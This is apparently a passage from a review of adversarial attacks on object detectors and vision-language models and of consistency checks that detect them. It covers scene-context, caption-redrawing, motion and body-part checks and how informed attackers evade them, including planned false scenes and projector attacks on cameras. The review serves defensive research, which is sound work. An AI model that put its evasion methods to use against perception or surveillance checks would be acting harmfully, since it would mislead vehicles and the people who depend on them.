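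Against unaware attackers, SCEME had done best on photographs containing one object, which suggested that it made little use of neighbouring objects. The result for informed attackers suggests the opposite, although the two experiments counted detections differently.

### A coherent scene can still be false

In one of ADC's successful attacks, the attacker made the object detector label a car in a car park as a television. The detector also reported a table where there was only car park. Televisions often appear near tables, so SCEME raised no alarm. In another photograph, the attacker made the detector label a car as a bicycle, and the detector also reported a nonexistent person on top of it.

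Yin and colleagues' attack specified the label "television" for the car and the true label for everything else. It did not specify the table, which presumably came from the search for a low alarm score, because a television in an empty car park was too out of place to pass the check.

A prediction is coherent if it agrees with the other evidence the check uses, and correct if it matches what was in front of the camera. Coherence is good evidence of correctness as long as errors occur one at a time. If an attacker who doesn't know about the check changes one label, the other labels are still correct and the wrong one conflicts with them. But an attacker who knows about the check can cause several errors that are consistent with each other.

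In the earlier toy example, relabelling the truck as a sofa set off the alarm because of the traffic light. If the attacker also relabels the traffic light as a second person, the scene becomes a sofa and two people. Sofas and people appeared together in 9% of the training photographs, compared with 6% for the rarest pair in the real street, so the check would rate the false scene as more normal than the real one.

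Yin and colleagues, who presented SCENE-BERT, suggested that context checks could work alongside methods that examine individual objects. A parts check, for example, might detect wheels and headlights on the "television". The attacker would then have to satisfy a third aim within the same budget, which should make the attack harder, though the parts network would be processing the same altered pixels. The attacker could not alter evidence from outside the image, such as a map showing a car park.

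### Planning the whole false scene

ADC found the table by optimising against SCEME. An attacker can also decide in advance which objects should accompany the false one.

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, chose which other objects to change or add by counting how often classes appear together in public photographs. For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, their plan also made it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair where there was none. They gave the added objects typical sizes and distances from the target.

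The experiment used 500 photographs from VOC and 500 from COCO, each containing two to six objects. The attackers built their perturbations using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then tried them on six other object detectors whose parameters they didn't have. They could see which labels came back and try again with more supporting objects, up to six queries. None of the six detectors had an explicit context check.

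On VOC, with an L∞ budget of 10, average success against the six was:

- 17.6% when the attackers changed only the target object
- 26.7% when they also gave other objects random labels
- 29.2% when they gave other objects labels that suited the false one

So most of the gain came from the extra attempts or from disturbing the rest of the scene, which may have helped by removing true context that contradicted the false label. Making the new context realistic, by choosing suitable companion labels, added 2.5 points. That choice should matter more against a separate context check, since random labels would often trigger the check.

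### One attempt against an explicit check

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) added a scene check to the target detector and did not let the attacker query it. The attacker got one attempt and never saw its output.

The check uses a table of which classes appear together in the training photographs. The basic version accepts a list of labels if every pair has appeared together at least once, and otherwise raises an alarm. A stricter version requires each pair to have appeared together more than a set number of times. The attackers had this table, which amounts to having the check's parameters, but in most tests they didn't have the parameters of the victim's object detector. They also measured beforehand which label changes succeed most often, and chose supporting labels accordingly.

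In one photograph of chairs at a dining table, the attacker wanted one chair to be labeled as a dog. An attack that ignored context changed the labels of three chairs to dog, bus and bird. Every change worked, but the check caught the odd combination. The planned attack produced two dog labels and a person label, and that combination passed the check.

The next table gives attack success rates with a budget of 10. An attack counted as a success only if it gave the target the chosen label and passed the check. The perturbations came from Faster R-CNN.

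| Dataset and attack | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, random labels for other objects | 30.4% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| VOC, target object only | 48.2% | 14.8% | 14.0% | 20.2% |
| VOC, planned scene | 70.6% | 23.2% | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| COCO, random labels for other objects | 39.6% | 14.2% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| COCO, target object only | 47.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 18.4% |
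| COCO, planned scene | 58.2% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 25.0% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise the comparison with random labels, which makes planning look very effective. Changing only the target is a more realistic baseline, because an attacker who didn't know about the check would have no reason to introduce random labels elsewhere in the scene. Compared with that baseline, planning raised success on VOC from 48% to 71% when the attackers had the object detector's parameters, and from 14–20% to 23–28% when they did not. The gains on COCO were smaller.

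Every column used the same check, so the large drop from Faster R-CNN to the other three comes from the change of object detector. Using a detector unfamiliar to the attacker protected the system a good deal more than the context check did. In one failed attack, the attacker wanted the victim to label a horse as a cat, but it labelled the horse as a sheep. ADC's attackers transferred their perturbations much more successfully, but between systems of the same design.

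Every success rate in the 2022 study counts only attacks that passed the check, so the rates don't show directly how many attacks the check stopped. The 2021 rates are no substitute, because those attackers used two models to build their perturbations and could make several attempts.

With a budget of 50 and full access to the object detector, attacks that changed only the target succeeded 60.0% of the time on VOC and 71.4% on COCO. Even if the check caused every failure, it stopped at most 40% of attempts on VOC and 29% on COCO. A rule that rejects only pairs of objects never seen together leaves an attacker many options, especially when people appear beside nearly everything. A higher threshold would reject more attacks, but also more unusual clean scenes, and Cai and colleagues don't report the false positive rate for either version.

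Allowing feedback made the attacks more successful again. On VOC, attackers could learn whether an attempt had worked and add another false object. After five queries, their success rates against the three unfamiliar object detectors were between 36% and 46%.

Cai and colleagues also compressed the attacked VOC photographs slightly by saving them as JPEGs at a quality setting of 95. They say their attack survives this, and at large budgets it mostly does. At a budget of 10, though, success against the three unfamiliar object detectors fell from 23–28% to 15–21%. Compression takes very little computation and gave a fair amount of protection here, although the attackers hadn't prepared for it.

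### Co-occurrence statistics are easy to get

In the 2022 experiments, the attacker and the defender used the same co-occurrence table. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely the case in practice and leave tests with different tables to future work.

Cai and colleagues' 2021 study gives some idea of how serious a mismatch might be. For the 20 classes that VOC and COCO share, they built a table from each dataset showing how often the classes appear together. They then compared each class's figures in the two tables and found an average correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. They conclude that an attacker could use either table in place of the other.

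The correlation may slightly overstate the match, because people appear often with most classes in both datasets, and one large shared value in every row can raise a correlation considerably. Both datasets also consist of everyday photographs, so the result may not hold in a warehouse or an operating theatre.

But the attacker doesn't need a very accurate table. A defender has to account for rare combinations, such as a boat beside a cow, or the check will raise false alarms on genuine scenes. An attacker can use a few common combinations that would appear in almost any collection of photographs. So a defender can't count on keeping this knowledge secret, and training a check to accept more genuine scenes also gives the attacker more scenes to imitate.

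Attackers may not need to count how often objects appear together. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP, an openly available model trained on images and text, to represent the relationships between objects in a scene. It used CLIP to train a network to perturb photographs with several objects, and the perturbations could fool classifiers the network had not been trained against.

### Later checks and tests

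Yin and colleagues call for better context models, perhaps designed specifically for defence. Cai and colleagues recommend more sophisticated models and constant updates to training data and classes. *AEGIS* (2026) lists scene coherence and reasoning over graphs of related objects among recent approaches to detecting attacks. A better model could provide a sounder basis for rejecting the television in the car park, but an informed attacker can optimise against it too if it is a neural network.

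*X-Detect* (2023) reports more encouraging results against informed attackers, although its method does not check scene context. It looks for adversarial patches, visible patterns that an attacker places in view of the camera, and is designed for use in shops. Attackers who used X-Detect's parameters could not produce a patch that both fooled the object detector and escaped X-Detect. In one test with a relaxed version of the attack, the patches fooled the object detector 89% of the time, but X-Detect's two combined versions flagged 93% and 96% of the patches that fooled it.

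The paper's conclusion that evading X-Detect is not possible is too strong, because a search that fails to find a solution may just be a poor search. Another detector caught most of Carlini and Wagner's first attempts, but they got past it by using a better loss.

The 2026 check by Chen and colleagues compares the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation network. It counts an object as consistent only if both networks predict the same class in the same place. To pass the check, an attacker would have to make both networks predict the same false object while their predictions still match for most of the other objects.

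The published attacks each targeted one network, but some also made the other network much less accurate. An attack on one version of Faster R-CNN reduced the mean average precision of a segmentation network with the same type of feature extractor from 19.8 to 1.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. The check could still detect the attack because the two networks made different mistakes, but an attacker who knew about the check would try to cause the same mistake in both.

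The 2021 experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that an attacker can fool two networks at once about a single object. With a perturbation budget of 20 on VOC, they designed each perturbation to change only the target's label in both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen false label in 65.2% of the photographs and YOLOv3 in 67.8%. Those figures add up to 133%, so both must have reported it in at least 33% of the photographs. Two object detectors may be easier to fool together than an object detector and a segmentation network, and these attackers did not have to keep the two in agreement about the rest of the scene.

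## Checks that use vision-language models

UnMask needed people to outline object parts, and the scene checks needed counts or models of which objects appear together. A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text, so a developer can describe what to look for in ordinary words and add a new kind of object by writing another sentence. SCENE-BERT also used language, but only a small artificial vocabulary.

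Like other second sources, a vision-language model can be attacked, and it may also share a component with the model it is supposed to check. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* that most developers rely on a small pool of open models. Many of the studies below use versions of one of these models, CLIP.

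CLIP has two encoders. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of "a photo of a bicycle", "a photo of a bird" and so on, and picks the closest. An attack on CLIP moves the image's embedding towards that of the wrong text. A check that uses the same image encoder starts from the altered embedding, so it may also accept the wrong label.

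### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far protect CLIP-style classifiers with a check that uses the classifier's own encoder. They wrote 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. The check measures how similar an image is to each prompt, then reduces the 70 scores to a response profile of 43 numbers. Nearly all of these belong to four groups:

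- Category statistics (30 numbers) give the total, average, spread and maximum of the scores in each category, and how concentrated the response is in a few categories.
- Graph features (8) measure whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores.
- Residuals (2) measure how far the scores in the two strongest categories are from those of clean training images.
- Stability features (2) measure how much the embedding and the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.

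To compute the graph features, the check links each prompt to those closest in meaning. One feature adds up the squared differences between the scores of linked prompts, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Suppose "truck" and "bus" are linked with strength 1. If a clean image scores 0.26 and 0.25 on them, the link adds 0.0001 to the total. If an attack changes the scores to 0.27 and 0.19, the link adds 0.0064.

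The last of the 43 numbers is the length of the image embedding. The paper defines the embedding as scaled to length 1, so this feature would always be 1 and carry no information. The software may instead use the length before scaling.

A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the profile into a suspicion score. It learns from both clean and attacked images, whereas UnMask needed no attacked images.

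The profile doesn't include the predicted label. UnMask checks whether the features found in an image fit the predicted class, such as whether a bird should have wheels, but this check only tests whether clean images tend to produce similar profiles. If an attack made a ship look exactly like an ordinary frog to the encoder, the ship's profile would match an ordinary frog's and the check would miss the attack.

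### How response profiles perform against each attacker

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three image encoders on the small-photograph datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their attacks included PGD, MI-FGSM, AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack (CW), and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack had an L∞ budget of about 10 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and about 8 out of 255 on STL-10.

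Against attackers who didn't know about the check, the ROC-AUC was between 0.910 and 0.9995 when the check was trained on the same kind of attack. When it was trained only on PGD, the ROC-AUC was still between 0.901 and 0.998 on the other four attacks. This is useful because a defender can't know in advance which attack to train for.

A separate experiment used attackers who took the detector into account. The next table compares results with the ViT-B/16 encoder for these attackers and for unaware ones.

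| Dataset and attack | Unaware, check trained on this attack | Unaware, check trained on PGD | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

An attacked image outranked a clean one only 77 to 86 times in 100, down from about 99 in the earlier experiment. The two set-ups differed somewhat, so the attackers' knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

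The results for informed attacks are still well above chance, but it's hard to know how much to trust them, because a badly designed attack would make the check look better than it is. The paper says the attacks included "detector-aware optimization" but gives no loss function for it. It also doesn't report how often these attacks fooled the classifier, or how many the check caught at a fixed false positive rate.

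*GeoDetect* (2026) describes a related detector that looks for unusual distances between embeddings, and reports that it remains effective against attackers who know about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four detectors of this general kind against informed attackers and found average ROC-AUCs of 0.648 to 0.752, compared with 0.793 and 0.838 for the response profile. Both papers report resistance to informed attackers, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's figures suggest that this resistance depends a lot on who designs the attack.

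The only detection rate reported at a fixed false positive rate is for a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 by an attacker unaware of the check. The check caught 92.85% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images, so most flagged images would be clean if attacks were rare.

A much simpler check, which uses only CLIP's confidence in its chosen label, sometimes did better than the response profile. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, it had a higher ROC-AUC for four of the five attacks, although all the scores were above 0.98. On STL-10 it did far worse, with a ROC-AUC of 0.674 for PGD. The response profile's main advantage is that it works fairly well everywhere.

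### Where the signal comes from

The CIFAR-10 experiment also measured the contribution of each group of features.

| Features | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| Category statistics only | 74.10% |
| Category and residuals | 76.45% |
| Category and graph | 83.95% |
| Category and stability | 88.25% |
| All 43 | 92.85% |

Two stability features helped more than eight graph features. The stability features measure whether small changes to the image disturb the encoder's output. This check resembles feature squeezing and has little to do with the meaning of the prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test the stability features alone, so the results don't show how much the 70 prompts add.

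Measuring stability is also the slowest part of the check, because the encoder has to run on the original image and three altered copies. The full check takes about 30 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics card, compared with 13 without the copies and 6 for the confidence check. It is still much faster than UnMask's part detector.

An informed attacker can target the shared encoder, because every feature in the profile except the two stability features is calculated from one encoder output. If an altered image of a ship produced the same output as a real photograph of a frog, all but the stability features would match the frog's exactly. A small perturbation probably can't produce an exact match, but the attacker only needs to get close enough to pass. The stability features are harder to satisfy because the embedding also has to stay close when the image is shifted or blurred. An attacker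 can include the shifts and blurs in the optimisation, and a convincing test with an informed attacker would include them.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, compare two images instead of comparing an image with text. Their system protects models that describe images or answer questions about them, and it works in three steps:

- The protected model writes a caption for the image.
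- A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new image from the caption.
- One or more image encoders convert the original and the new image into embeddings, and the check raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the model caption a bicycle as "a bird on a branch", Stable Diffusion draws a bird, and the encoder's embeddings of the two images should have low similarity. The check doesn't need a list of classes, so it can handle any caption that Stable Diffusion can draw.

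The check also misses details that the caption omits. If the caption is "a street with cars", it omits the sign on the corner, so the new image can't reveal that an attacker changed how the model classifies the sign. The main attacks in the study tried to replace the whole caption with a randomly chosen one, which makes the comparison easy.

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on seven vision-language models and two ordinary classifiers, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images in each run. When it used Stable Diffusion and averaged over five encoders, MirrorCheck caught 78% to 91% of attacks on four captioning and question-answering models and flagged roughly 9% to 22% of clean images. This is at best about the same as UnMask and AmI.

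A later version of MirrorCheck picks the drawing model and the encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' parameters each time. In 12 tests on vision-language models, it correctly classified between 67% and 99% of the clean and attacked images. One of MirrorCheck's two versions had the best score in nine of the 12 tests, though several other methods tied with it on LLaVA. On MiniGPT-4 it reached 67%, while three other methods reached 85%. These results don't fully support the paper's statement that MirrorCheck consistently beats other methods.

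MirrorCheck is also slow. The full process takes about 15 seconds per image. Using fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse. These speeds might be acceptable for reviewing uploads but not for driving.

### When the attacker and the check use the same encoder

In one of the study's results, the check failed when it shared an encoder with the model it protected. When the protected model was UniDiffuser and the shared encoder was CLIP ViT-B/32, attacked images had an average similarity of 0.807 to their redrawn versions, compared with 0.750 for clean images, so the attacked images looked more consistent. The check caught 37% of attacks and flagged 64% of clean images, so reversing its decisions would have improved it. With a different encoder, it caught 92% of the same attacks and flagged 9% of clean images.

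Fares and colleagues warn that an encoder can be unreliable if the attacker used it to make the attacked images, which probably explains the result here. These attacks alter an image until an encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a picture of the false caption. The check then generates its own picture of that caption, and the same encoder gives it an embedding close to that of the altered image. This may not be the full explanation, because accuracy with ViT-B/32 was 90% when ControlNet generated the picture.

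The study includes two tests against informed attackers. Captions make such attacks harder because words are discrete, so an attacker can't follow a gradient through them. To get around this, the researchers trained a small network on 34,000 examples to connect the captioning model's internal features directly to the drawing model. The attackers could then optimise the pixels through the whole system, averaging over its random choices.

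In the main test, the attackers had a budget of 8 and access to every part of the system, including all ten encoders it might choose from. Detection accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and above 98% with seven or more. With one encoder at the highest noise level, it was 71%.

Those figures come from ten image pairs. Even if the check had caught all ten attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test is encouraging and much more serious than most in this field, but it is far too small to support a general claim of 98% accuracy.

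The second test used a different attack and varied which of the check's encoders the attacker knew. The attacker substituted a similar public encoder for each one they didn't know. These are the accuracies without added noise.

| Encoders in the check | Attacker knows all | All but one | All but two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | not applicable |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
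| 4 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

If half the images were clean, as in the main experiments, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a check with one encoder that the attacker knew was almost useless. With noise added to that encoder's parameters, accuracy was exactly 50%. With five known encoders, accuracy was 75% without noise and 85% with it. Every result is a multiple of 5%, which suggests the test used about 20 images, so differences of five or ten points mean little, though the drop from 90% to 55% is harder to dismiss.

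Fares and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that accuracy remains high even if the attacker knows all the encoders. They also argue that an informed attacker faces a contradiction, because the caption has to change a lot while the picture generated from it must still resemble the original. That would be a contradiction if a person judged the resemblance, but the check uses encoders, and the 55% result shows that an attacker can satisfy at least one encoder without making the two pictures look alike.

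As with SCEME, the check made attacks somewhat less effective even when it failed to detect them. When attackers tried to pass the check, the average similarity between the captions they produced and the target captions was 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for attackers who ignored it.

### Asking a model directly

The most obvious check is to ask a capable multimodal model whether the label fits the image. Published tests of exactly this seem scarce, but two of MirrorCheck's baselines are similar. One used CLIP to score how well the protected model's answer fitted the image, and its accuracy was 51% to 62%. The other gave the image to five vision-language models, including the protected one, and flagged it as adversarial if their answers differed too much. Its accuracy was 57% to 70%.

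Fares and colleagues prefer to compare images, citing evidence that models like CLIP handle word order and relationships poorly. That explanation seems insufficient here, since most of the false captions were random and CLIP shouldn't need grammar to tell a bicycle from a bird. It is at least as plausible that CLIP shares a weakness with the attacked models, because many of the attacks worked by altering embeddings in encoders similar to CLIP's. The five models in the other baseline may have disagreed about clean images too, because a photograph can be described in many ways.

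Newer models may do better. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models whether an image contained an adversarial patch, after showing them similar patches and images from a database of known attacks. Gemini 2.0 answered correctly up to 98% of the time, and the best open model up to 95%. But the models could look for the patch directly because it is visible, so these results don't show whether they would detect a wrong label on an image that looks normal.

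A separate model could at least avoid sharing an encoder with the model it checks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, 2025) fine-tuned vision-language models for driving tasks such as reading traffic signs, and explored running them alongside a car's existing perception system. Attacks reduced accuracy by 33% to 74% in ordinary networks, but by less than 8% on average in the fine-tuned models. This makes the fine-tuned models promising as a second source of predictions, at least against attackers who target only the first network.

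### Correcting the answer instead of raising an alarm

When a detector only flags an image, someone still has to decide what to do with it. Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC), a method by Liu, Du and colleagues, instead tries to recover the right label for every image, without flagging any. UnMask also relabelled images, but only those it had flagged.

SCC builds on an earlier method called test-time counterattack (TTC), which changes an incoming image slightly before CLIP classifies it. As *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) explains, TTC looks for the change that moves the embedding away from its current, possibly corrupted, position. Liu and colleagues found that the embedding could end up near another wrong class, so SCC also gives it somewhere to go:

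- It runs a short TTC step, makes flipped and slightly noisy copies of the result, and averages CLIP's predictions for them.
- It uses that average to build a target, t, which is a mixture of the class descriptions weighted towards the likeliest ones.
- It searches for a correction δ that moves the image towards t and away from the strongest competing class.
- It applies δ, makes two more copies, and averages the predictions again to get the final label.

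In the third step, SCC maximises

4 · [cos(f(x + δ), t) − max over other classes k of cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)] + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f is CLIP's image encoder and tₖ is the text embedding of class k. The last term comes from TTC and rewards moving away from the starting point. No pixel may change by more than 4 units out of 255.

These are the average accuracies on 16 datasets under PGD.

| Method | Clean images | Attacked, budget 1 | Attacked, budget 4 |
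|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 20.63% |
| SCC | 60.21% | 51.68% | 27.88% |

(TTC's clean accuracy fell to 55.99% with the settings for the larger budget, and SCC's was 60.42%.)

SCC recovers most of CLIP's accuracy at the smaller budget and loses little accuracy on clean images. It takes about 0.0125 seconds per image. It also raised the average accuracy under attack of BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, from 0.08% to 34.00% on six datasets. About two-thirds of attacked medical images would still get a wrong label, and a doctor would get no warning.

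As with response profiles, much of the benefit comes from using slightly altered copies of the image. SCC was right on 39.18% of attacked images with neither of its additions, 39.76% with only the target and competing-class term, 48.01% with only the altered copies, and 51.68% with both.

The main comparison leaves out R-TPT, a slower method that adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image. Liu and colleagues compared SCC with R-TPT only on a dataset of textures, where SCC correctly classified 34.6% of attacked images and R-TPT 32.8%. The omission matters because R-TPT can be much stronger than TTC. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that R-TPT correctly classified 82.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and TTC 18.4%.

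SCC uses CLIP's encoder to make the prediction, choose the target and calculate the correction. If the averaged prediction is wrong, the correction pushes the image further towards the wrong class. The attackers in these tests had CLIP's weights and gradients but no access to SCC's later operations, so they were unaware of the defence, although the paper says its tests include adaptive attackers. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which uses a similar correction, states that its attackers were unaware of the defence.

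*ATAC* (2025) reports informed attacks on TTC and on its own correction method, with a budget of 4. Both methods lost most of their robustness, though ATAC kept significantly more than TTC and took much longer to attack. The more successful attacks were not designed to avoid the correction. SCC starts with a TTC step, so it may have the same weakness. An attacker could also include SCC's later steps in the optimisation, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

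## Tests on video, driving data and simulators

The checks described so far use one image at a time, but a car's camera records the same object many times, so a check can also compare predictions across frames. An object's label should stay the same, so a stop sign 40 metres away should still be labelled a stop sign at 20 metres. The object should also move the way objects of that type normally move. If two cameras record it, it should get the same label in both views.

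The early methods used these expectations without considering what any object was. Xiao and colleagues (2018) ran a segmentation network on random overlapping patches of an image and compared the labels where the patches overlapped. AdvIT (2019) compared a video frame with a version predicted from its neighbours. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) argue in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that AdvIT works only against perturbations of limited size, because an adversarial patch can stay consistent with the motion in the video. Similar checks exist for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cho, Cao and colleagues, in *ADoPT*, test whether an object's points are consistent with earlier scans.

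### Comparing a label with the object's movement

PercepGuard, the system of Man and colleagues, asks whether an object moves like the thing it is supposed to be. It works with an object tracker, which links an object's boxes across frames into a track. Each box b consists of four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. A small recurrent network R reads the boxes in order and updates a running summary g:

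gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

After each box, the network predicts the object's class from g. If the track is long enough and the prediction differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It never receives the pixels, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker altered them.

The shape and position of an object's box help identify the object. A pedestrian's box is tall and thin and usually near the edge of the frame, while the box of a car in front is wider and stays near the centre. But PercepGuard would have little chance of telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign, because both stand still and have boxes of about the same shape.

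Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on dashcam videos from the BDD100K dataset, with five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks), and on videos from the CARLA driving simulator. It wrongly flagged 5% of clean tracks in the BDD100K videos and 8% in the CARLA videos. The researchers linked the detector's boxes into tracks by matching them to the datasets' correct boxes. A car on the road has no correct boxes, so its tracks would be messier.

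In the main tests, attackers put a patch on a car to make the object detector YOLOv3 label it a person. All the attackers had full knowledge of the object detector. The informed attackers also had PercepGuard's parameters and added its output to their loss. Patch sizes are in pixels, on a 416 × 416 frame.

| Videos | Attacker | Area altered | Fooling rate | Detection rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
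| Recorded | Unaware | 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Recorded | Informed | 20 × 20 | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Recorded | Informed | 40 × 40 | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| Recorded | Informed | 60 × 60 | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Recorded | Informed | Over half the frame | 88.1% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Simulated, with speed data | Informed | 60 × 60 | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

(For the attack on over half the frame, the paper prints an overall success rate of 62.7%, but its own formula gives 50.8%.)

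PercepGuard holds up much better than SCEME did against ADC, as long as the patch is small. To evade detection, the attacker has to change the shape of the car's bounding box as well as its label, and a small patch on the car gives little control over the box. An attacker with a powerful projector could also alter the road and surroundings, and in the simulation of that attack, PercepGuard missed more than half of the successful misclassifications.

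The version in the last row also uses the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. If a tall, thin box stays directly ahead of a car doing 40 miles an hour, it is not a pedestrian. The 99% detection rate comes from this version, which had a false positive rate of about 8% in the simulator, but the paper's abstract lists it with the 5% false positive rate from the recorded videos. The detection rate rose from 86% on recorded videos without speed data to 99% on simulated videos with it, so the change of dataset may explain part of the improvement.

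Still, the speed data matters, because detection fell when attackers could falsify it. Attackers who controlled the car's speed sensor as well as the camera image reduced the detection rate to 85%, and those who also controlled the LiDAR reduced it to 73%. A check works much better when it uses evidence that the attacker can't alter through the camera.

Man and colleagues also tried SCEME's features in a recurrent network, using recorded videos and four classes. With the appearance features alone, the network was 97% accurate on clean objects and detected 98% of 200 attacked ones. With the gate values, either alone or added to the appearance features, accuracy fell below 40%. The researchers attribute this to the gates carrying less information about context, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding less informative values to the appearance features shouldn't lower accuracy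 so much. The network probably failed to train properly on the longer input.

### A screen on the back of a truck

The same team then tested the attacks with real vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of one vehicle and followed it in another with a dashcam. In other runs, they used a small projector on the following vehicle's dashboard. They filmed 45 videos in a campus car park and on a campus street, and counted an attack as effective if it changed the label for three frames in a row.

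PercepGuard, trained on simulated driving with speed data, detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the monitor showed ordinary pictures of people while both vehicles moved at about 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

The informed attackers' patches changed the label in 45.5% of attempts with the monitor and 20% with the projector, and PercepGuard detected every successful attempt. The attackers had computed the patches beforehand from video of an earlier drive. On the road, the boxes became less stable, which made the false track less convincing.

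But at that distance, the monitor could only show a patch of about 20 × 20 pixels. On recorded videos, informed attackers had almost never got past PercepGuard with patches of that size either. The road test therefore confirms that small patches fail, but it did not test the 60 × 60 patches that sometimes succeeded. Man and colleagues estimate that those would need a screen of at least 120 inches, costing perhaps $40,000.

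### Matching tracks to bodies and vehicles

An attacker can cause a crash without changing a label. In a tracker hijacking attack, the label stays correct but the bounding box drifts away from the object, so the car in front appears to move into the next lane. Since real cars change lanes, PercepGuard might well accept the false track.

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, address this by looking for the object's parts. UnMask used only the names of parts, whereas VOGUES also uses their positions:

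- One network isolates each person or vehicle, and another marks points such as the head and limbs, or the wheels and bumpers.
- VOGUES draws a box around each set of points.
- It tries to pair every set of points with exactly one tracked object of the same class. The area their boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover.
- If anything is left without a partner, it raises an alarm.
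- If everything has a partner, a recurrent network checks whether the points have moved plausibly since earlier frames.

When an attack hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian's head and legs are still in the image, and no tracked object accounts for them. This makes VOGUES useful against hiding attacks, which SCENE-BERT barely detected on COCO. VOGUES can't detect appearing attacks, because a projected picture of a person also has a head and legs. Muller and colleagues point out that such pictures can fool people too.

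VOGUES detected 100% of attacks on vehicles in 197 recorded driving videos and 99.49% of attacks on people in 19,562 images when the attackers did not know about it. The rates were the same for hijacking, hiding and miscategorisation, which suggests that none of these attacks disturbed the network that finds the parts. The researchers left out footage in which noise stopped the object detector or tracker from working, so the rest was probably easier than average.

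They also filmed 101 successful physical attacks. VOGUES detected all 32 attacks on pedestrians and 63 of the 69 on vehicles. The six misses were similar cases, such as distant vehicles in the dark. On clean data, its false alarm rate was 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance.

### How much an informed attacker has to change

Muller and colleagues accept that an informed attacker who can change every pixel without limit will always get past VOGUES, so they measured how large the change had to be. Their attack minimised the perturbation while trying to fool the tracker and move the detected body parts to match.

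On average, it changed each pixel by 127 units out of 255, whereas ADC had defeated SCEME with a budget of 10. The paper describes the perturbations as 49.9% stronger than those of unaware attackers and, in its abstract, as 30 times stronger than in earlier work. The 49.9% figure looks like a mistake. The average change of 127.27 is 49.9% of 255, so the figure appears to be the size of the change, not an increase over another attack.

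Either way, the change is very large, and its size may be due more to a weak attack than to VOGUES. Painting the whole frame mid-grey would change no pixel by more than 128 units, and most pixels by much less. It would also hide every object together with its parts, which is what two of the four attacks set out to do. The recurrent network might flag everything vanishing at once, but a search for the smallest perturbation should at least have found one smaller than 127 units. The 127 units that one attack used are therefore not a lower limit on what an attacker needs.

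A more realistic test used 40 simulated videos and allowed changes only to surfaces that a projector could reach. The informed attackers' success rate fell by only 15 percentage points, because VOGUES detected 10% of attacks and another 5% failed to fool the tracker. But the simulated projector had unlimited brightness. In street tests with a real projector, VOGUES detected every informed attack that fooled the tracker, because ambient light washed out part of the pattern and some true body parts remained detectable.

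So the good result on the road depends heavily on the projector. Muller and colleagues estimate that a bright enough one would cost about $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 for use in daylight. The daytime price would deter most people, but the night-time price might not stop someone trying to get past the cameras of a valuable building. Protecting such cameras is one of the uses Muller and colleagues have in mind for VOGUES.

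### Asking a language model about the tracks

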